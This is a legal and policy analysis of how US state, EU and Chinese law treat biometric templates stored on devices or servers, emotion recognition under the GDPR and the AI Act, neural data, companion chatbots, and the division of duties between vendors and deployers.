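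### How far the Samsung ruling reaches

The Seventh Circuit decided the case on the pleadings, taking the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asking whether they amounted to a claim. It did not find that Samsung's templates stay on phones, so another plaintiff with evidence of uploads or remote access could still sue.

The court also assumed without deciding that the templates were biometric data under BIPA. The trial judge's second reason for dismissing the case was that the app could group similar faces but not identify anyone. The federal appeals court for the western states held in *Zellmer*, a 2024 case against Meta, that BIPA requires the ability to identify people, while several trial judges have held that a scan of face geometry is enough. If the *Zellmer* view prevails, a gallery app could fall outside BIPA even when its maker stores the templates on its own servers.

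Like the *Clay* ruling on damages, this one only predicts how the Illinois Supreme Court would read BIPA. *Barnett* makes the prediction safer, though the state judges in that case relied partly on the users' freedom to refuse. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) notes that the ruling binds only federal courts in the circuit. Its practical reach is wider, because most BIPA cases start in federal court or move there. The firm still advises companies to offer notices, consent and retention policies where they can.

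*Hazlitt* is in one of those federal courts, and its plaintiffs asked in August 2024 to represent a class of users. They may still have an argument after the Samsung ruling, because they alleged that only Apple could access the faceprints. They would have to prove that allegation, whereas the 2021 decision relied largely on Apple's control over the software's design.

### Who is responsible under EU law

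The GDPR's main duties fall on the controller, whether or not it possesses the data or has access to them. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that a Jehovah's Witnesses community could be jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it had no access to them. A regulator examining a gallery app could ask who decided that the app would group faces and how it would do so, an approach close to the argument that failed against Samsung.

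A phone's owner usually has no duties under the GDPR, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. The exemption does not cover controllers or processors that provide the means for those activities, but a firm that only sells software and has no further part in its use is not normally a controller. It is uncertain how a European court would classify the maker of a gallery app.

In 2018 the French regulator, the CNIL, accepted that the household exemption can apply to fingerprint and face recognition in personal phones. The user alone must decide to use the feature, and the template must stay in a sealed part of the phone that outsiders cannot reach. The GDPR applies in full when an organisation sends the template to its own servers. For an ordinary unlock feature, the result resembles *Barnett*. The CNIL's conditions would help the Samsung plaintiffs more than the control test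 does, because they alleged that they had no say.

A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the device itself. Article 5(3), best known for cookie banners, requires the user's consent before anyone stores information on a phone or computer or accesses information already there. The main exception is for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has asked for. In guidelines finalised in 2024, the European Data Protection Board explained that the rule still applies when software computes a result locally and then sends it to a server.

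This can subject local processing to a stricter rule than cloud processing. Suppose the call centre scores a customer's anger on its own servers from the audio of an ordinary phone call. It may be able to rely on legitimate interest, as long as the score reveals nothing about her health. If it instead calculates the score in an app on her phone and uploads only the result, less of her data leaves the device, but the upload needs her consent because she did not ask for a service that scores her mood.

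The Digital Omnibus would move the device rule for personal data into the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note that the Cypriot presidency prepared in June, lists new exemptions from consent, including one for preventing fraud. That exemption might cover an app that reported failed voice checks but would not cover one that reported anger. The EU's data protection authorities support fewer consent requests but warned that splitting device protection between two laws could create uncertainty, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026).

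### Four ways to store a face at an airport

The Board's Opinion 11/2024, which it adopted in May 2024 at the CNIL's request, goes into the most detail on where a biometric template may be stored. Airports and airlines wanted to use facial recognition to let passengers through bag drops, security and boarding gates, and the Board compared four designs for doing so.

| Where the template is | Who controls it | Comparison | The Board's view |
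|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | Passenger | One to one | Can comply, with safeguards |
| In a database at the airport, encrypted | Passenger, who alone holds the key | One to one | Can comply, with safeguards |
| In a database at the airport | Airport operator | One to many | Does not comply |
| In the cloud | Airline or its supplier | One to many | Does not comply |

The Board examined storage limits, security and data protection by design. It did not decide whether passengers' consent would be valid, so a design that passes these tests still needs a legal basis. It objected to the two company-controlled databases because passengers would have lost control of their templates, a single breach could expose many people, and a less intrusive design could achieve much the same result. The Board rejected the airport operator's database even though it would typically have kept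 templates for only 48 hours. The airline's cloud database was worse because it could have kept them for as long as the customer had an account.

The Board accepted one database stored at the airport and rejected another stored there because passengers held the key only to the first.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, argues in slides on airport biometrics that one-to-one checks would require a new permission or verification at check-in, security and boarding, which would bring back the queues that face recognition was meant to remove. It wants to let passengers agree once to a "one-to-some" system, which compares each face with a limited group, while airports keep a non-biometric route open. It reports that 47% of travellers had used biometrics in the past 12 months and that 70% would share biometric data for airport processes.

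Those figures show that passengers want faster airports, but they are weaker evidence of whether passengers care who keeps the template, since people can want face recognition and still prefer to hold their own key. IATA has a better case on accuracy. If the group were 200 passengers on one flight and the false match rate were one in 10,000, someone not booked on the flight would match a passenger about 2% of the time, far less often than in a large database. But neither accuracy nor a passenger's consent protects a shared database from a breach, which is the Board's concern.

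### Sole control

The Digital Omnibus would add a similar preference to the GDPR. Companies now usually need explicit consent for a biometric check. The Commission proposed an exception to Article 9 for verifying someone's identity when the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are under that person's sole control. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* links the exception to the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app in which people will keep official credentials on their own devices. A company using the exception would not need explicit consent, but it would still need a legal basis under Article 6, such as a contract.

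In the May 2026 draft, the Council of the European Union tightened the explanation of sole control in two ways.

- The person must be able to decide when and how a company uses the data, and the company must lack the technical capacity to read them in decrypted form or to use them beyond the comparison itself.
- The Commission's version would have let a company gain knowledge of the data for a very limited time during the check. The Council's draft removed that allowance and extended the ban to enrolment.

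The draft gives two examples that qualify: a template stored only on the person's device, and an encrypted template that the company stores while only the person holds the key. The Board accepted both designs for airports. The exception covers one-to-one comparison but not database searches, so IATA's one-to-some system would not qualify.

The draft also tells companies to choose a method without biometrics where possible, and the less intrusive of two equally effective methods. The data protection authorities had welcomed the exception on condition that the person keeps sole control, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that they asked for wording of this kind. The call centre would therefore have to explain why a PIN isn't good enough, which is hard because a PIN is less convenient than a voice check but can be just as effective.

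An airport gate that compares a passenger's face with her template normally has to decrypt the template first. If the airport's engineers can read the gate's memory at that moment, the airport arguably has the capacity that the draft's strict wording forbids. The passenger's phone could make the comparison instead, but it would need a trustworthy picture of her face from the gate. Another possibility is a sealed chip in the gate that nobody at the airport can read.

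Voice is harder because the call centre may record the customer's calls. Even if her phone holds the only voiceprint, the vendor could compute another from a recording. A plain recording is not biometric data, so on a literal reading she arguably still has sole control, although only the law would stop the vendor from doing so.

The June presidency note kept the exception, and on 21 October the Council replaced the earlier drafts with its negotiating position, a 179-page text (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The May draft defines sole control in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not itself a rule. The details of the definition can still change before the law is final, and whether it allows brief access or none decides whether many existing gates would qualify.

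### Data that stay in someone else's camera

In July 2022 the CNIL published its position on "augmented" cameras, which add software that counts people, estimates their age or flags their behaviour. It held that the GDPR applies even when, as sellers of the software often point out, the analysis happens in the camera and the images disappear within moments. It also found that passers-by can seldom exercise their right to object, because the camera has analysed them before they can refuse. It did not accept gestures such as shaking one's head at the camera as a substitute. The CNIL therefore thought that many such uses need a specific law, except where the aim is to produce anonymous statistics.

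In July 2025 it applied similar reasoning to cameras that estimate the age of customers in tobacco shops. It considered them neither necessary nor proportionate, because the estimate can be wrong and the shopkeeper can ask for proof of age.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued measures on face recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation must keep face data inside the recognition device and may not send them out over the internet, unless a law provides otherwise or the person gives separate consent, meaning consent to that particular step. The organisation may keep the data only for the shortest time its purpose requires, and it may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method achieves the same purpose. The measures exempt activities that develop the technology or train its algorithms.

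Under the Chinese default, a gate at a block of flats stores residents' templates on the gate itself, so a thief cannot take every building's templates by breaking into one central server. But the building's manager controls the gate. The manager would probably be in possession of the templates in Illinois, and the residents would lack sole control under the Council's draft. Keeping templates on each device can also slow erasure, since the manager may have to delete three copies for a resident who uses three gates.

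### Three designs compared

If the call centre checks customers' voices through an app, it could keep each voiceprint only on the customer's phone and receive a yes or no after each check. It could instead store the voiceprint encrypted on a server, with the key on the phone. Or it could leave the voiceprint on the phone but upload the scores the app computes, including one for anger. The last column of the table assumes that the EU adopts the May wording.

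| Design | Illinois after *G.T.* | EU law now | Draft sole-control exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only on the phone | Probably no duties under BIPA | Explicit consent if the call centre controls the check; possibly none for the phone's own unlock feature | Fits |
| Encrypted template on a server, key on the phone | Unsettled | GDPR applies, and explicit consent is needed | Fits if the server never has a readable template, even at enrolment |
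| Template on the phone, scores uploaded | Unsettled for match scores; anger scores probably outside BIPA | GDPR applies to the scores, and uploading anger scores needs consent | Covers the voice check at most |

Illinois and the EU nearly agree on the risk when the voiceprint is only on the phone, but they regulate it differently. After the Samsung ruling, BIPA would probably not apply to the call centre at all if it could not access, modify or use the voiceprint. In the EU, the call centre would still have to explain the processing, offer an alternative and have a legal basis for a check that it designed. The draft exception would remove only the need for explicit consent. In both places, the customer could erase the voiceprint herself by deleting the app's data, without waiting a month for an answer.

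EU and Illinois law differ more sharply over an encrypted copy on a company's server. For the EU authorities, the deciding factor is who holds the decryption key. An Illinois plaintiff would argue that the company holds the file, can delete it and can refuse to return it. BIPA also protects information based on an identifier however a company stores or converts it. The company would reply that it cannot read or use the file, which is the kind of control the Samsung court looked for. But *Barnett* and the Samsung ruling both relied on the absence of any copy on a company's server, and Mayer Brown expects companies whose designs transmit biometric data to need a different defence. A judge would probably not dismiss such a suit at the pleading stage, so a careful call centre would obtain a written release.

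Encryption also lets the customer make her voiceprint unusable by destroying the only key, even if the call centre is slow to delete the file. She should still ask for the file to be deleted, because a weakness discovered later in the encryption could make it readable. Encryption also prevents the call centre from comparing a new caller with everyone it has enrolled, so it cannot easily notice one fraudster opening ten accounts.

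Uploading scores can undo much of the benefit of keeping the template on the phone. In a simplified example where the template is two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), someone who can submit the list (1, 0) to the software gets back a cosine similarity of 0.6, and submitting (0, 1) returns 0.8. Those two exact scores reveal the whole template. A template of 32 numbers would take 32 such queries. Real software normally accepts a voice instead of a chosen list and may round its scores, which makes the attack harder. But the company that writes the app can decide what it accepts, so a stream of exact scores might give the company the technical capacity that the Council's draft forbids. A yes-or-no result reveals far less than an exact score.

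The legal status of a match score is also less clear than that of the template. If a call centre stores a match score of 0.96 under a customer's account, a plaintiff in Illinois could argue that the score is biometric information, because it comes from a voiceprint and helps to confirm who she is. BIPA probably does not cover the anger score, because it identifies nobody. In the EU, the customer can ask for a copy of both scores, or for their erasure on the usual grounds. The sole-control exception could cover the voice check but not the anger score, which is not needed to verify anyone.

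An app can also move from the first design to the third without any visible change. The Illinois judges in *Barnett* gave no weight to Apple's power to update its software because nobody had alleged an update that affected the templates. If an update began uploading the templates, the company would control them, and BIPA would require notice and a written release before the first upload.

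## From 2022: limits on reading emotions

An anger score doesn't identify anyone, so the Illinois statute probably doesn't cover it, and the GDPR may allow a company to produce one without consent. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ruled against a bank that had analysed its callers' emotions for more than three years without telling them. The EU has since banned some uses of emotion recognition, partly because legislators doubted that it works.

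### How the software arrives at a feeling

Facial analysis software finds the face in an image and either measures movements, such as a lowered brow, or passes the pixels to a neural network. Older voice software measures pitch, loudness and speed, while newer systems use features from a network trained on large collections of speech. Text tools analyze only the words.

All three usually finish in the same way. The model computes a raw number *z* for each emotion on a fixed list and converts the numbers into shares that add up to 1:

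$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw numbers are 2 for "angry", 1 for "neutral" and 0 for "happy", the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The 0.67 only means that "angry" fits the recording better than the other two labels, though an agent who sees "anger 0.67" may think the caller is fairly angry. The shares add up to 1 even if the caller is in pain and the list has no label for pain.

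The developer also needs labelled examples. Nobody can look up what a stranger on a recording felt, so developers usually hire actors to perform emotions or pay listeners to label what they hear. A model trained on listeners' labels learns to predict those labels. Its test score measures how often it matches them, so it can score well and still be wrong about what the caller felt.

### What the tests have found

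In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of more than 1,000 studies of facial expressions. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, so software that looked for scowls would miss most anger. People also scowl when concentrating. The review described three shortcomings: limited reliability (the same emotion doesn't always produce the same expression), lack of specificity (the same expression accompanies different emotions) and limited generalisability (the findings don't carry over well between cultures and situations). Recital 44 of the AI Act gives the same three as reasons for its ban.

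Tests from 2025 used newer models and more natural material. In an international challenge at the Interspeech conference, teams sorted podcast speech into eight emotional categories. The challenge used macro-F1, which combines the share of each emotion's clips that a system finds with the share of its guesses for that emotion that are right, then averages the scores across emotions. A system that found 40% of the angry clips, and was right about 40% of the clips it called angry, would score 0.4 for anger. Tiantian Feng and colleagues reported that their best single system scored just above 0.4 overall, which beat more than 95% of the submissions.

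Video combines a face, a voice and words. *MME-Emotion* (2025), a benchmark of more than 6,000 clips, tested 20 models that process several kinds of input, and the best scored 39.3% on recognition. Text is easier in some languages. In a 2025 competition on detecting six emotions in short texts, the best English entry had a macro-F1 of about 0.82, but the best Yoruba entry stayed below 0.5. The video and text tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. Models have improved quickly since 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but they still learn from listeners' labels.

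Sellers can argue, with some justification, that a call centre only needs to know who sounds angry, not what callers feel, and that listeners are a fair standard for that. But even a tool that matched listeners well would raise many false alarms, because most callers aren't angry. Suppose 50 of 1,000 callers sound angry, and the tool catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 40 angry callers and 95 others, so about 70% of its alerts are wrong. These mistakes do little harm if an alert only leads to a polite call back, but they do much more if a manager uses the scores to rate the agents.

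### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the callers' emotional states. It ranked the callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back. The system kept the results with the recording for 45 days, according to the regulator's summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The bank also used the analysis to rate its call staff, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*.

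The Hungarian authority came across the analysis during another procedure and opened an investigation in 2021. It examined the period from May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to September 2021. The bank had told callers nothing specific about the analysis and had no technical means of acting on an objection. It knew this when it planned and ran the system. Its own impact assessment had concluded that the software posed a high risk to people's rights. The assessment listed safeguards, including informing callers and letting them object, but the bank had not put them into practice.

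The bank had also written an assessment of its legitimate interest in the analysis. The authority found that the bank had no valid legal basis and had not properly balanced its interests against callers' rights, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to bring the rest of the processing into line with the GDPR within 60 days. It also fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, which DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022) describes as the authority's highest fine to that date.

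The authority based this result on the GDPR's ordinary rules. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it did not treat the voice data as special-category data. It also did not examine the rule on automated decisions, because employees chose whom to call. A company therefore can't defend a mood score simply by showing that the score identifies nobody and that a human makes the final choice. The authority also wanted a separate balancing of interests for the employees, whose subordinate position makes them vulnerable.

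### An objection that nobody could make

Budapest Bank's callers had a right to object but could not use it in practice. They did not know that the software existed or that they could refuse, and they had no way to reach someone at the bank who could exclude their calls. Article 21(4) of the GDPR is meant to prevent this by requiring a company that relies on legitimate interest to point out the right to object explicitly, separately from other information, and no later than its first communication with the person.

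If a customer rang the bank on 1 March, the software analysed her call that night, so an objection the next morning would have been too late for that call. If she asked for a copy of her data on 20 March, the bank had until 20 April to answer, but the 45 days ended on 15 April. An employee would have decided whether to ring her back well before then.

Secrecy also distorts the evidence about what people want. Callers who don't know about the analysis won't object to it, and the company can present the lack of objections as a sign that nobody minds. A low refusal rate is informative only if the company has told callers about the analysis.

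With a workable opt-out, the bank would tell callers about the analysis at the start of the call and let them press a key to refuse. The key would have to set a marker that the nightly job checks before it opens a recording. This would take little engineering, which makes it harder to excuse a bank that ran the system for years without an opt-out.

### Three levels in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates emotion recognition at three levels. The amending law of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the date for one of them. The table uses the final text of that law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

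| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people, Article 50(3) | Emotion recognition systems, except some that the law permits for fighting crime | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules, Annex III | Emotion recognition systems outside the ban | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |

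The law postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the wording of Article 50(3) alone.

### The ban at work and in education

According to the Commission's examples in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a call centre may not use webcams or voice software to track its employees' anger, but it may use voice software on its customers without breaking the ban. Because a call recording contains both voices, the vendor has to separate them and discard the agent's to avoid scoring the agent too. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission addresses this overlap only briefly, in an example that requires safeguards and rules out tracking employees. Budapest Bank's use of such results to rate its staff would now be a likely target of the ban.

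The Commission reads "workplace" and "education" broadly, so the ban covers recruitment and admissions as well as jobs and classes. The Dutch data protection authority extends it to home working and online lessons. The ban is based partly on the weak science behind emotion recognition and partly on the imbalance of power, since an employee or pupil can hardly refuse.

The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. Therapeutic uses need a certified medical device. Monitoring staff for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. Preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify either, because "safety" means protecting life and health. An employer that qualifies may not reuse the data for anything else. A system that warns a lorry driver about fatigue needs no exception, because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

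The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes inferring intentions, but its ban mentions only emotions. Software that analysed employees' faces in video meetings to predict who was planning to resign might therefore escape the ban. The Dutch authority reads the ban as covering both emotions and intentions. This reading is more sensible, because a worker has at least as much to lose from a guess about resigning as from a guess about sadness, but an employer could still argue that the text covers only emotions.

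### The high-risk rules and older systems

Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) list call-centre software that estimates customers' satisfaction or anger. They also list a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate, even if only the wearer sees the result. A vendor can't avoid the category by saying its tool detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger. The draft also acknowledges "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of all such systems.

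High-risk rules include requirements for risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to emotion tools, because developers must first decide whether to measure accuracy against what listeners heard or what the person felt. Someone will also have to test whether a tool works worse for some groups. The 2026 law lets providers and deployers of high-risk systems use special-category data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

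Callers to a call centre may wait much longer than December 2027 for this protection. The high-risk rules won't apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. A vendor that sells one unit in time may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. In November 2027, for example, a vendor could launch a tool that detects callers' anger and then sell it unchanged for years. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

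Read literally, the same provision exempts operators of older high-risk systems from the whole Regulation, apart from the bans. Every lawful emotion recognition system is high-risk, so a call centre with an older tool could argue that it is exempt from the duty to tell people under Article 50(3). The argument is probably weak, because the amending law's recitals describe a grace period for the rules on high-risk systems, and the Commission says the transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026. A call centre would be unwise to rely on it, particularly as the GDPR requires it to inform callers anyway.

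### A notice without a choice

Since August 2026, a deployer must tell everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system, including children, that it is operating. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to the analysis of recordings as well as to live use, so it would cover a nightly analysis like Budapest Bank's. The deployer must give the notice no later than the first exposure, in a clear and accessible form, which can be spoken, written or an icon. One of the Commission's examples is a pop-up before a computer game that tells players the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

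Article 50(3) doesn't require the deployer to give its reasons, offer a way to refuse or delete anything. "Software on this line estimates your emotions" would satisfy it. The caller's rights to object and to know the purpose come from the GDPR. The Commission suggests that deployers can sometimes combine the AI Act and GDPR notices. The guidelines also state that telling people doesn't make the processing lawful. A deployer that copied only the AI Act's wording would correct half of Budapest Bank's fault, since callers would know about the analysis but not that they could stop it.

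### Why text falls outside

All three levels depend on biometric data. Since the Commission doesn't count the words of a text as biometric, software that infers anger from an email falls outside them.

The call centre could exploit this by converting each call to text and having a language model label the emotions in the transcript. If the model receives only the words, the Commission's reading suggests that neither the high-risk rules nor Article 50(3) applies. An employer could label its staff's emails or chat messages in the same way without breaking the ban. If the software also passes on vocal clues to emotion, such as a raised voice or a long pause, it is using biometric data and the rules apply.

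There is a case for treating text differently from faces and voices. Much of the evidence against emotion recognition concerns faces and voices, whereas a customer who writes "I am furious" has reported her own feeling. Treating every program that sorts angry emails as high-risk would also catch ordinary customer service software. But the other reason for the ban, the imbalance of power, applies just as much to text. An employee can't easily refuse when her manager receives a daily mood score based on her messages. The GDPR still applies, so an employer would have to show a legal basis and inform staff.

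An Illinois law passed in August 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. The ban applies only in therapy, but it covers any type of data, including transcripts and voice.

### Signals from the nervous system

Headbands that record the brain's electrical activity are sold for meditation and sleep, and some estimate stress or focus. Several US states have extended their privacy laws to neural data such as this, though their definitions differ.

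| State | What counts | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Neural data used, or intended for use, to identify someone | Refuse consent |
| California (2025) | Activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, but not inferences from other kinds of data | Limit certain uses |
| Montana (2025) | Data from neurotechnology, under the state's genetic privacy law | Refuse consent |
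| Connecticut (2026) | Activity of the brain and spinal cord only | Refuse consent |

Connecticut's law would cover the brain signals from a headband that estimates its wearer's stress but is not used to identify anyone. Colorado's probably would not. California's law would cover a wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand, but Connecticut's probably would not. A smartwatch that infers stress from heart rate falls outside most of these laws' definitions, even though it may show the wearer the same stress score as the headband. Because the laws protect particular sources of data, a company may avoid them by estimating the same feeling from another source.

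Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the US company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. Emotiv argued that it kept only anonymised data. The order applied only to Girardi, who was able to go to court, so other buyers would need their own rulings or a statute.

### Confidences to a companion

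People talk about grief, loneliness and sex with companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. A text-only companion isn't specifically high-risk under the AI Act. According to the May draft, a companion could become high-risk if its maker intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. If the maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the 2026 law makes the EU's AI Office, rather than a national authority, responsible for supervising the companion.

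These services first faced action under data protection law. In February 2023 the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered Luka, the US company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing before the 2023 order, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no way of checking users' ages although it claimed to exclude minors. The regulator opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model. A fine doesn't delete conversations, so users who want theirs deleted still have to request erasure under the GDPR. If users wrote about their health or sex lives, Luka probably needed their explicit consent to process those messages.

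China has proposed more specific rules. Draft measures on human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, would require providers to let users delete their chat history. Guardians could ask providers to delete a child's chat history. Providers would need separate consent to train models on users' conversations, and generally could not share them with third parties without clear consent.

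The Chinese draft would also require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. That could save lives, but it would make emotion inference compulsory and create a record of the provider's own judgement of the user's state. A right to delete chat history may not cover that record. A stronger rule would require providers to delete both the chat history and the assessment, perhaps after a short period in which they could review how they had handled an emergency.

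US laws on AI companions have focused on immediate safety. New York's law, in force since November 2025, and California's, in force since January 2026, require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the companion isn't human. Neither gives users a special right to delete what they told the companion. Californians can request deletion under the state's general privacy law if the company is large enough to be covered, but that right applies to data collected from the consumer, so it may not cover a mood profile the company inferred.

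Few US rules prevent a company from using what people tell a chatbot to choose what it shows them. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and advertisements, and people could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first, and said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation for advertising. The topics it listed did not include loneliness after a divorce. In most US states, a user who writes to the assistant about that loneliness has shared no biometric or neural data, and none of the rules on emotion recognition protects her.

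## From 2024: developer and deployer

Most call centres buy their voice software, as the employers, banks and shops in the earlier cases usually did. When a customer refuses a voice check or wants her voiceprint erased, either the seller or the user of the software may therefore have to act. Under the GDPR, that depends mainly on who makes the decisions about the data, and under BIPA, on who obtains or holds the data. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides duties between the company that built a system and the one that uses it, even if neither keeps any customer data. A vendor can therefore have many duties under one law and none under another.

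### Deciding together

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides the purposes and means of processing in practice, regardless of the wording of a contract. The European Data Protection Board distinguishes essential means, which the controller must decide, from technical means, which a processor may choose. Essential means include whose data the software uses, which data, and for how long. Technical means include the algorithm and the servers. If the call centre decides to check callers by voice and to keep voiceprints for two years, it is a controller even though its staff couldn't explain how the software works.

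Two companies can also be joint controllers, and the Court of Justice interprets the term broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German training company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. The company argued that it had no control over Facebook's cookies and never saw the data behind the statistics. The Court held the company jointly responsible because it had chosen filters that shaped the statistics and had given Facebook the opportunity to collect the data. The Court added that joint responsibility need not be equal.

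*Fashion ID* (2019) limited the idea. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. When a page loaded, the visitor's browser sent data to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked the button or had an account. The shop gained free publicity from the button, and the Court held it jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

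These rulings make it hard for a call centre to blame its vendor, because even a call centre that receives only a monthly chart of callers' anger has chosen to have those calls scored. Under *Fashion ID*, however, it is not responsible for everything the vendor later does with the recordings.

Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree who will inform people and answer their requests, and to make the essence of that agreement available to them. Whatever the agreement says, a customer can exercise her rights against either company. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the EU Court of Justice held that companies can be joint controllers without a formal agreement, so they can't avoid these duties by not writing one.

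Generative AI makes the roles less clear, because a developer that offers a model over the internet still makes decisions about how the model handles data. In 2024 the ICO suggested that developers and deployers of such models would often be joint controllers. It kept its position on controllership after consulting, according to SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024).

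### The processor's contract

When the vendor only follows the call centre's instructions, Article 28 requires a contract between them. Under it, the vendor must:

- process the data only on documented instructions
- keep them secure and confidential
- get permission before passing them to another supplier
- help the call centre answer customers' requests
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the call centre chooses
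- provide the information needed to show that it complies, and allow audits

A customer who wants her voiceprint erased can ask the call centre without knowing who the vendor is. The call centre passes the instruction to the vendor, which must pass it to any company that hosts the files. This works only if the call centre knows the whole chain, and in Opinion 22/2024 the European Data Protection Board said that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available.

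If data is stolen, the vendor must likewise tell the call centre without undue delay, and the call centre normally has 72 hours from learning of the theft to notify the regulator. The May 2026 draft from the Council of the European Union would require notification only where a breach is likely to pose a high risk to people. The theft of a voiceprint database would probably still meet that test.

### When the vendor trains on the calls

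Vendors often want to keep recordings to improve their products. A vendor that uses a call centre's recordings to train its own model for its own customers is processing them for its own purpose. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. The vendor is therefore a processor when it checks a caller's voice for the call centre and a controller when it trains its model on the same recording.

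A vendor that reuses data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, even if its contract lets it "use data to improve services". Under January 2022 guidance from France's CNIL, a processor may reuse data for itself only with the controller's written permission. Before giving permission, the controller must test whether the specific new use is compatible with the original purpose, so it cannot give blanket permission. The people concerned must also be told. The call centre would therefore have to decide whether a customer who rang about a late parcel would expect her voice to be used in a commercial product.

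The vendor needs its own legal basis for training, and it has to tell callers who it is and why it is using their data. It may hold only clips without names, which makes writing to the callers impractical. The sensible solution is for the call centre's notice to name the vendor, explain the training and include a link callers can use to object before the vendor removes their customer numbers.

*Fashion ID* suggests that the call centre is jointly responsible for handing over the recordings if it permits the training in return for a discount or a better tool. The vendor would remain responsible for the training.

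### Who pays under the GDPR

Article 82 lets a person claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. A controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage it causes. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, each owes the person the full amount, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

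Suppose the call centre tells the vendor to delete the voiceprints of 2,000 former customers. The vendor forgets, the call centre never checks, and a thief steals the voiceprints. If a court sets the damage at €300 each, the customers can claim all €600,000 from the call centre. If the court finds the vendor 75% responsible, the call centre can recover €450,000 from the vendor. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the call centre bears the whole loss.

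Customers must still prove they suffered damage. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR is not enough by itself, although the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Either company can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible.

Separately, the Court held in the Lithuanian case that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way that the controller could not reasonably be taken to have accepted. A call centre therefore benefits from a clear written ban on AI training, since without one a regulator may conclude that it accepted the practice.

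### Buying a model that someone trained unlawfully

A call centre may handle its own customers' data lawfully and still use a model that its developer trained on unlawfully obtained voice recordings. In Opinion 28/2024, the Board says that if the model still holds personal data, the deployer should carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law in training it. The Board's examples of what to consider are where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. It expects a more detailed assessment where the deployer's use poses greater risks.

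A shop buying face recognition software trained on Clearview's pictures could hardly claim not to know that they were collected unlawfully, because several European regulators have publicly fined Clearview. A call centre whose vendor describes its training data as "licensed and public sources" would find it harder to tell whether the data was collected lawfully. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems that process personal data to declare that they comply with the GDPR, but the European Data Protection Board doesn't treat such a declaration as conclusive.

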